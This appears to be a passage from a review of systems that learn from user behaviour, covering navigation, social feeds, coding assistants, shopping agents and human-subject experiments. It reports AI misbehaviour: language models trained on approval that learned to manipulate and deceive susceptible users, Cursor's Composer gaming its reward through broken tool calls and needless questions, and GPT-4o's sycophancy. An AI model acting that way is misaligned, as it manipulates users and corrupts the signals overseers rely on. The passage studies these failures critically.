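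When the researchers used the predictions to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, ImplicitRM again did best, as judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. These results show that accounting for silence and uneven propensities helps when the data follow the equation. The method assumes that users never copy an answer by accident or copy a bad one to show a friend, but real users do both.

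### When models learn to win approval

Most of the experiments above used existing records. If a model keeps learning from reactions to its own answers, as some deployed products do, it may also learn to elicit those reactions. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training language models with reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The approval represented explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, but a system could similarly learn to get users to copy its answers or talk to it for longer.

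The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception in settings based on practical uses of chatbots. In one set of experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Training can favour such a narrow strategy because it can win slightly more approval than honesty. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation. Honest answers win approval from 70% of users in both groups, while manipulative answers win approval from 95% of susceptible users but only 20% of the others. A model that manipulates everyone gets 21.5% approval on average. A model that manipulates only susceptible users and is honest with the rest gets 70.5%, compared with 70% for a model that is always honest. Given enough conversations, reinforcement learning can exploit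 this half-point difference, but people could easily overlook it in a product's statistics. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

Williams and Carroll also tried continuing the models' safety training alongside the training on approval, and using other language models as judges to filter out problematic answers. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

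Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show how quickly a model would learn to manipulate real people, or how many it would affect. Li and colleagues later found that simulated users give much more usable feedback than real ones, so learning from real users could be slower. It could still be unsafe, because a popular service can collect far more reactions than any of these experiments used.

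Later studies of real logs provide little reassurance either. Jin and colleagues found that harmful feedback was common enough to make filtering important, but their filter relied on a reward model's quality scores, and a persuasive falsehood might score well enough to pass. The benchmark results for their method, for DRIFT and for SLIFT are averages over many requests, so a model that treated one user in fifty badly could still do well on every benchmark.

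## Deployed systems that learn from what users do

Companies train navigation apps, social media feeds and coding assistants on records of how people use them. They can use these records to measure how well a model predicts behaviour. They can also run an A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a product, to find out which version people use more. Neither method can show by itself whether people are better off. An A/B test also usually can't show what people would have done without the product, because both groups have it.

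### Route planning in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023, revised 2024), Google researchers describe what they believed was the largest real-world study of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their road network has about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a permitted turn onto another segment.

The data came from trips people made over a two-week period while the app was navigating. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. They split the trips by date, with 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The average drive was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

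Training started with a hand-tuned rule that scores a route by its predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Inverse reinforcement learning then adjusted the rewards to fit the recorded trips better. After training, the app can store the rewards and use an ordinary search algorithm to find the best route between any two places. This is much faster than running a trained model at every junction each time somebody asks for directions.

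The expensive part of training is predicting what drivers would do under each trial set of rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL gives some probability to every possible route, which requires many rounds of calculation across the network. A cheaper method compares the recorded trip with the single best route, but it copes badly with drivers who don't take the best route. The researchers' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines the two approaches:

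1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, calculates the total reward of the best route from each segment *s* to the destination. This is the starting value, v₀(s).
2. RHIP updates these values H times, using the formula vₕ(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, s′) + vₕ₋₁(s′)). The sum covers every segment s′ that the driver could turn onto next, and r is the reward for that turn. Each update takes in the alternatives one step further ahead.
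3. From each point on a recorded trip, RHIP predicts that the driver will make noisily rational choices for H steps and then follow the best route.
4. It adjusts the rewards to make the driver's actual turns more likely.

In the earlier example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. If the point where those two split is within the horizon, RHIP gives the separate path a probability of one third, as maximum-entropy IRL does. If the split is beyond the horizon, RHIP treats the separate path as one of two options and gives it a probability of one half.

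A horizon of ten steps produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way too, considering all nearby options and approximating the rest. But the differences in accuracy were small, so this is weak evidence about how drivers think.

The main measure of success was how often the model's best route matched the driver's route exactly. For driving worldwide, this rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned rule to 49.6% with RHIP, which the researchers report as a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, which they tested only in selected cities, they report a gain of 24.1%. Results from these cities show where the improvement came from:

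| Source of the rewards | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned rule | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, simple linear model | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, separate adjustment for each part of the network | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3% | 55.6% |

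Much of the gain came from the separate adjustments, of which the worldwide model had about 360 million. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. With the same kind of reward model, RHIP beat the next-best algorithm by about 0.2 percentage points, with p-values of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers. The researchers call both differences statistically significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

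Some of these adjustments corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned rule sent drivers on a long detour, and training corrected this by raising the reward for the gated stretch. In Spokane, training lowered the reward for a stretch that the map wrongly marked as drivable. These corrections improve the directions, but they reflect facts about the roads rather than drivers' preferences. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the gain came from them.

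Traffic may also have affected the inferred preferences. The model used travel times based on historical traffic, so a driver who avoided an unusual jam would appear to dislike the road. The researchers found that rewards learned in one region worked less well in others, which they attribute to local preferences, but local map errors and traffic could have the same effect.

The navigation app was giving directions during the recorded trips, so some drivers were probably following its advice. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences, but they describe no correction for the app's influence.

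Some evidence suggests that drivers did not always follow the app's directions. The researchers considered having the model choose among the roughly five routes that Google's service returns for a trip, but rejected this partly because the driver's actual route was often not among them. This evidence is limited because the live directions may have differed from those five routes, and a driver who departed from the directions even once would not match any route exactly.

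If the hand-tuned rule resembled the app's live directions, drivers who followed the app would have made the rule look better, so the true gain could be larger than reported. Once the app uses the new rewards, the model may instead appear more accurate just because more drivers follow its routes, an example of performative prediction.

Google could measure its influence on drivers' choices by varying which route it lists first. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 60 take whichever route is listed first, 30 always take the river road and 10 always take the main road. Google will then record 90 drivers on the river road when it lists that road first and 30 when it lists it second. The difference of 60 is the number of drivers who followed the order, and three quarters of the other 40 preferred the river road.

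An exact match doesn't show whether a driver arrived sooner, felt safer or would choose the same route again. The researchers write that they applied the final model at large scale in Google Maps, but they report no results from drivers who received its routes.

### What engagement-based feeds leave out

A social media feed influences behaviour more than a navigation app does, because people can respond only to posts they see. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. People can linger on a tweet because they admire it or because it appals them. Twitter's internal A/B tests showed that users spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

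In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether the ranking also selected tweets users said they wanted. They recruited 806 US users through a crowdworking site over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

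Participants then answered questions about these tweets in random order. They judged each author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and reported how the tweet made them feel about both sides. Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary.

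Although the platform had detailed records of what people engaged with, participants rated its ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher overall than chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would score higher than about 52% of chronological ones. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than chronological order by 0.18 SD.

The content differed more than the ratings did. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets, but slightly happier too. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the content.

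These results fit the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which impulsive behaviour can increase engagement without making users better off. But they don't prove that impulse is the cause. Some people may not want to admit in a survey that they enjoy political fights, or may value such tweets in ways that a single question doesn't capture.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, out of roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following people's stated wishes could therefore leave them with fewer opposing views. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile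 ones, the feed had much less hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side.

The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm influenced even the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

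In a later field experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured this influence by randomly assigning US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. The 4,965 people who completed the study were paid to stay on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they mostly or always did. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

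Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted their views on policy and current political events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction, but seven weeks may be too short to change it, so the feed may still have affected users' welfare. The results do show that a platform could record a clear rise in engagement without any detectable improvement in how people said their lives were going.

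The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the algorithm, about 10% followed such accounts whether or not they were switched to the chronological feed. Their political views did not change significantly either.

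Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Because of this learner influence, switching a system off doesn't recreate what people would have done without it. Researchers who studied only the people who began on the algorithm might have concluded that it had no political effect. The participants had chosen their original feeds, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from differences between the people in them.

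The political direction matches the result of an earlier experiment by Twitter staff and academics. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), that experiment involved about two million users and found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

Asking users what they want before building a feed may improve on ranking by engagement, but perhaps not by much. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds generated from interviews with users. Participants preferred these feeds to a baseline 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. A separate group set up their feeds by hand through a structured form, and their preferences split almost evenly between those feeds and the baseline, so people may need help to say what they want.

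For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18–24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with less reliable sources in a mock feed. When asked to design a feed for a fictional person, participants chose more reliable sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. Kim and colleagues excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so the sample can't show how common the conflict is. Choosing for a fictional person may also bring out ideals that people wouldn't follow in their own feeds.

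### Coding assistants that learn from acceptance

Code editors can collect a more direct response than lingering on a post. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the feature handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains the model behind it on which suggestions programmers accept or reject.

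The company wanted to avoid distracting programmers with poor suggestions. As a simplified example, the post assigns a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

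GitHub Copilot, which competes with Cursor, apparently used a separate filter to decide which suggestions to show. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, which found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 features and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. They guess that the score estimated the probability of acceptance. Cursor instead trains the suggestion model itself to sometimes make no suggestion.

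Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. The method needs user reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. At the time of the post, releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers did the same amount of work, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers would benefit from fewer interruptions, but they would get little additional useful code.

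Acceptance is also a poor measure of how much a suggestion helped. Suppose a suggested bug fix has a 20% chance of being accepted and would save ten minutes, while a closing bracket has a 90% chance and would save one second. The fix would save two minutes on average, but under the simplified reward the system would hide it and show the bracket. Accounting for the length of the suggestion might help, but a short fix can save more time than a long block of routine code.

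Designers must also decide when a lack of response counts as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, which records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spent twelve seconds checking a complicated suggestion, the system would record a rejection, which could teach the model to favour suggestions that people can accept quickly.

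### How Cursor's coding agent gamed its reward

Cursor later applied similar training to Composer, a model that can read files, edit code and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company converts users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model about every five hours. Before each release, Cursor runs automated tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse.

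They argue that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer, and that learning from live use avoids this weakness of simulated training. Li and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated chatbot users supports their argument.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Programmers often accept code and then delete it, so an edit staying in the code is better evidence that the programmer wanted it than the edit being accepted. But code can also stay because nobody has checked it, and the number of dissatisfied messages can also fall because unhappy users have left.

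The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these results. Composer's response time also fell by 10.3% in the same tests, so users may have complained less because they waited less.

Jackson and colleagues also report two ways in which Composer gamed the signal. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so invalid calls never received a negative reward. Composer began to produce them on difficult tasks.

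To see why, suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1 and the model has a 30% chance of success. A genuine attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training makes genuine attempts less likely on such tasks but has no direct effect on broken calls, so broken calls become relatively more common. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

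In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are often appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but the reward made asking always safer than a risky edit, because the model lost points for bad code and none for code it didn't write. The rate of editing fell until staff noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to hide with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice when the model fails to help. This is plausible for broken tool calls and unnecessary questions, but less so for behaviour that users like and would object to if they understood it, such as a confident explanation that hides a bug. Those users would complain less, and the company's figures would improve.

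### Learning from purchases

An online shop can use purchases as evidence of satisfaction. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a conversational shopping assistant on logs from a deployed service. Three of the five researchers work at the Chinese retailer JD.com.

The first stage of training uses only conversations that ended in a purchase. The assistant ranks the available products and earns more reward the higher it places the one the customer bought, with 1 point for first place, about 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The second stage also includes conversations that did not end in a purchase, and it uses customers' follow-up remarks, such as a complaint that the assistant ignored a stated requirement.

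Treating a purchase as a success assumes that the customer bought the right product. A customer who returns the item the next week still counts as a success, and one who rightly decides to buy nothing is left out of the first stage. Customers could also choose only from the products on offer, so the log can't show whether they would have preferred something else. Zhang and colleagues report that their method gave better recommendations than competing methods in tests on logged conversations. These tests show that the assistant can predict past purchases better, but they don't measure whether shoppers who used it would be more satisfied.

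### When explicit ratings misled OpenAI

Even when a system asks users for ratings, the ratings don't fully capture what people want. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

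The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

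OpenAI's account fits Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users, although OpenAI describes a general shift in tone rather than the selective targeting of vulnerable users seen in those experiments.

The signals OpenAI used to check the update had similar weaknesses. In its A/B tests, the company looks at ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and most automated evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users.

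In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if users enjoy flattery at first and later regret relying on it, but might not if they never find out that the advice was bad. The company also said it would block future releases over testers' concerns, even when A/B tests looked good.

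## Experiments with people who know a machine is learning from them

Companies that learn from their users' behaviour rarely know what those users believe about how they are being learned from. Researchers can vary these beliefs by randomly dividing people into groups and telling each group something different about what a machine will learn from them. They then compare how the groups behave. Cen and colleagues did this with a music player, and other researchers have used a bargaining game and job applications.

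### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online to test their model of strategic users, who choose a response partly for its effect on later recommendations. They analysed the behaviour of 657, after removing 28 with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme behaviour. Each person used the music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another point in it.

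The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196 chart songs in 16 genres. Nothing participants did affected what they heard, so differences between the groups could not come from the recommendations. Only the instructions varied, in two ways:

- Before the first session, some participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The others read that the study aimed to find out what music the general population likes.
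- Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. The remaining participants learned nothing about the algorithm and used the player as they would use Spotify.

Combining the two sets of instructions gave six groups, so Cen and colleagues could estimate the effect of each instruction using everyone's data.

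Participants who thought the algorithm focused on likes and dislikes reacted to 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it focused on listening time. The abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, though these averages imply about 1.8. People with no information about the algorithm fell in between, about three songs from either group. The instructions had changed how likely people were to press the buttons, but a developer who saw only the logs might conclude that the people in the likes group had much stronger opinions about music.

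Expecting personal recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for almost a fifth less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to get through and rate more songs.

### Were participants just pleasing the researchers?

In many experiments, participants do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Someone who reads that an algorithm uses likes may take this as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to think the effect does not explain their results.

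Their best evidence is that people who read the description of listening time, which didn't mention likes or dislikes, used those buttons less than people who had read no description. A participant who only wanted to please the researcher would have had no obvious reason to use them less. But someone who normally presses them to inform an algorithm might do so less often after concluding that this one gave them less weight. Or people may have just forgotten about the buttons because they were concentrating on how long to listen.

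Cen and colleagues also point out that each participant saw only one of the two statements about whether recommendations would follow, and that neither statement explained how the algorithm worked. Participants would therefore have found it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. But telling people that an algorithm will try to learn their tastes from their interactions may itself encourage them to interact more.

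They also found that the prospect of recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more for older people. This difference is only weak evidence against a demand effect, because younger and older people might also differ in how they try to please a researcher. No other difference by age was statistically significant.

Cen and colleagues found no sign that learning that likes matter had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations than on people who did not. The effect should have been larger if participants wanted better recommendations. They suggest that people who were not expecting recommendations may have kept up habits from their own music apps. These people may also have wanted the study to record their tastes accurately, even though they would get nothing in return. The experiment is therefore better evidence that behaviour depends on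 what people believe about an algorithm than that people are trying to improve their own recommendations.

### What people report doing on their own platforms

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the other answers were ambiguous.

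The 47% figure is rough. The question gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the classification seems to have been unstable. The participants also take online studies, so they may know more about algorithms than most people.

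People described different behaviour in their answers. One listener hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another person presses "like" on videos they don't enjoy, and leaves the room while the videos play, to be "purposefully unpredictable". Others use private browsing, keep several YouTube accounts, or worry when a friend with different tastes searches for something on their phone.

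A platform would record a like from both the punk fan, who was trying to help the algorithm, and the unpredictable viewer, who was trying to confuse it. Likes meant to influence the algorithm also make A/B tests harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that likes could increase after a change because users enjoy the new recommendations less and are trying harder to correct them.

The experiment did not test whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations. It also cannot show how many participants behaved strategically, because it compares group averages and nobody can observe how the same person would have behaved under the other instructions.

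### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

According to Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017), most researchers interpret these rejections as a preference for fair treatment, because a responder has no strategic reason to reject a low offer. But if the responder's choices will train an AI, a rejection may affect what the AI offers later, so an observer can no longer assume that it reflects only dislike of the present offer.

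Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, compared responders who knew their choices would train an AI with responders who did not. The analysis of the first experiment included 213 people. Each played 24 rounds as the responder and was offered between $1 and $6 of a $10 sum in each round. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. In the training group, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. The 103 people in the control group read nothing about training and saw no webcam icon.

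The training group rejected more of the $1 to $3 offers, which the researchers classed as unfair, but not more of the $4 to $6 offers. The paper plots the rejection rates without listing them, but its test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 SD for unfair offers.

People in the training group may have been thinking of their own earnings, since rejecting low offers could teach the AI to make them better offers in the later session, when their bonus would be three times as large. Treiman and colleagues therefore added a group to their second experiment whose AI would face only other people. The experiment had 335 participants: 127 training an AI for themselves, 107 training one for others and 101 in the control group.

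Both training groups again rejected more unfair offers than the control group. The differences were larger this time, at about 0.62 SD for people training an AI they would meet and 0.69 SD for people training one for others. The two training groups did not differ significantly, so the hope of better offers later does not seem to explain the behaviour. Both groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, apparently because they were stricter about offers of $4.

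People gave up very little money to do this. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting $3 therefore cost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round, which had a one in 24 chance, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if they had more to lose, and cite research showing that responders accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher.

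### Other explanations for the rejections

People may treat AI players differently even when no training is involved. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, players facing an AI made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games tested. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which had 2,658 participants, found that people consider it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human.

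This does not explain the difference between Treiman and colleagues' groups, because everyone in their experiments faced AI and human partners equally often. Players also accepted similar shares of offers from both. Treiman and colleagues suggest the shares were similar because they showed each partner as a simple outline, while some earlier studies had used a real person sitting across the table.

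Reactivity is harder to rule out, because only the training groups saw a webcam. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers later removed the webcam icon to make people feel less watched, and the training group still gave up money to make the AI fairer. But people who think an AI will learn from their choices must also think their choices are being recorded. A better test would include a group who know that researchers will study their individual choices but won't use them for training.

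### Does the change last?

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five further experiments in which people again rejected unfair offers in order to train an AI, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an announcement by the researchers' university, WashU.

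The researchers also invited people back two or three days later and explained that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a first session of about five minutes. People might also have remembered how they played the first time and wanted to be consistent.

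Whatever the reason, these later rejections could not have been strategic adaptation, because the players knew that no AI would learn from them. Switching off the training may therefore not show how the same people behave without a learner, at least for a few days. It would be safer to record their behaviour before they hear about the training.

### Is the change deliberate?

A person might reject a low offer because they have thought about what the AI will learn, or just because the offer annoys them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate these possibilities in three experiments by changing the AI's role so that it would learn to respond to proposals that the participants, or other people, would make in a later session.

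This reverses the financial incentive, so a player who wants to make money should accept low offers. Accepting earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers from the player later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation when training the AI.

Some evidence links rejection to emotion. *Cognitive Reflection Predicts the Acceptance of Unfair Ultimatum Game Offers* cites experiments in which sad people rejected more unfair offers, while experienced meditators and people who had taken a sedative accepted more. But Bieleke and colleagues say the roles of intuition and reflection in the game are debated.

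The results of the 2025 experiments also have another possible explanation. People did not maximise their earnings, but a rejection doesn't show how much thought went into it. Someone may have thought carefully and decided that an AI should refuse unfair offers, even if this lost them money.

In the WashU announcement, Kool suggests that the experiments may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

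### When people don't read the notice

It was obvious to participants in the early experiments that they were training an AI. Users of real products usually learn this from a notice, which they may ignore. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) varied whether participants could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read about how their data would be used. Most people who had the choice opted in, but most did not read the information.

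People who opted in without reading the information behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long notices had about the same effect as short ones, and people spent about as much time reading either kind.

The readers may already have differed from the non-readers. Someone who cares a lot about fairness may be more likely both to read about an AI's training and to reject a low offer. Still, the result suggests that a legally required notice could change how a minority of users behave and leave the rest unaffected. A company that pooled all its users' data would then be mixing ordinary behaviour with behaviour changed by the notice.

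Treiman, Ho and Kool ran all these studies using the same game. They have replicated their main result many times, but replications by other researchers using other tasks would better show how far it generalises.

### Describing oneself to an AI

People may also adapt to an AI that is judging them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI rather than a human to assess them.

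Assessment differs from preference learning because a job applicant may benefit from an inaccurate picture of their abilities, while a listener usually benefits if a music service has an accurate picture of their tastes. The studies are still relevant because they show how people's beliefs about a machine can change the evidence it receives. One of them also included people who did not expect to be assessed, which is the closest these experiments come to an unobserved baseline.

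This was Study 3. Participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Some expected an AI to assess them, some expected a human to, and some just described themselves. Among the 1,138 people who completed both stages of the study, the average ratings in the first stage were:

| Expected assessor | Analytical rating | Difference from no assessor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 | – |
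| Human | 5.60 | +0.18 |
| AI | 5.85 | +0.43 |

People seem to present themselves as more analytical when they expect to be assessed, and more so when they expect the assessor to be an AI. If the human assessor's effect of 0.18 points is the general effect of assessment, the remaining 0.25 points of the AI assessor's effect come from the assessor being an AI.

At least four days later, the same people described themselves again, this time to a randomly assigned AI or human assessor. Those who went from no assessor to an AI raised their average rating from 5.39 to 5.87. This confirms that individuals changed their answers and that the difference was not only between different people.

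Goergen and colleagues treat the descriptions participants gave without an assessor as an approximation of the truth. The descriptions are only approximate because those participants still knew that researchers would see their answers, and because people can be wrong about how they think.

The change could affect who gets a job. If an employer required a rating above 6, 27% of participants would qualify when an AI assessed them but not when a human did. Some of them might have crossed the threshold anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

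### From self-reports to choices with consequences

Most outcomes in these studies are self-reports, and some participants were only imagining an application. In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college, and the AI and human conditions differed by 0.44 SD for the analytical approach.

A pilot study on the freelancing site Upwork used real job adverts for an event planner. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 for the job with an AI assessor and 4.02 for the one with a human assessor. Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee that applicants were split randomly between the two jobs, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

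Later studies gave people a reason to take their answers seriously. In Study 4, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, knowing that the result would determine whether they could join a research pool. Adding up the ranks of the analytical attributes gives a score from 10, if all four come first, to 26, if all four come last. An even mixture gives 18. The median was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an AI.

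This choice had real consequences, but it was a self-description, so it does not show that people would solve a problem more analytically if an AI were watching. The effect was also small, with a correlation of 0.11 between the type of assessor and the ranking.

The studies provide better evidence about why people change their descriptions. Goergen and colleagues proposed that people think AI values analytical qualities. To test this, they had some participants in Study 5a write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants had a median score of 20, the same as people with a human assessor. The median was 18 for people who expected an AI and had not questioned their expectations.

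In Study 5b, some participants were told that it was a mistake to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition. They described themselves as slightly more intuitive than people with a human assessor did. The instruction drew attention to intuition, so a demand effect may explain some of this reversal.

People also adjusted to a mixed process. In Study 6, the median score was 18 when an AI made the assessment, 20 when a human did, and 19 when an AI handled the early stages and a human made the final decision. As in the music experiment, people's behaviour depended on how they thought the system worked, even though they knew little about it. If their beliefs were wrong, applicants could have been emphasising qualities the assessor did not value.

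### Hiding information from AI systems

Unlike the people who pressed more likes in the music experiment, some people try to give an algorithm less information. Research on users of AI assistants provides some evidence of this, but it mostly concerns what people say they will do.

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), people used a chatbot with a privacy panel. Seven participants said they had become more cautious about what they shared. One had started removing private data from prompts or replacing it with fake data where possible.

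When users withhold information from a system that learns from conversations, its record is incomplete, but when they fake information, the record contains false evidence. For example, someone asking for advice about tiredness might leave out their medication or name a different one. In both cases the advice may be unsuitable, and the developer couldn't tell from a complaint about it that the user had withheld or changed something.

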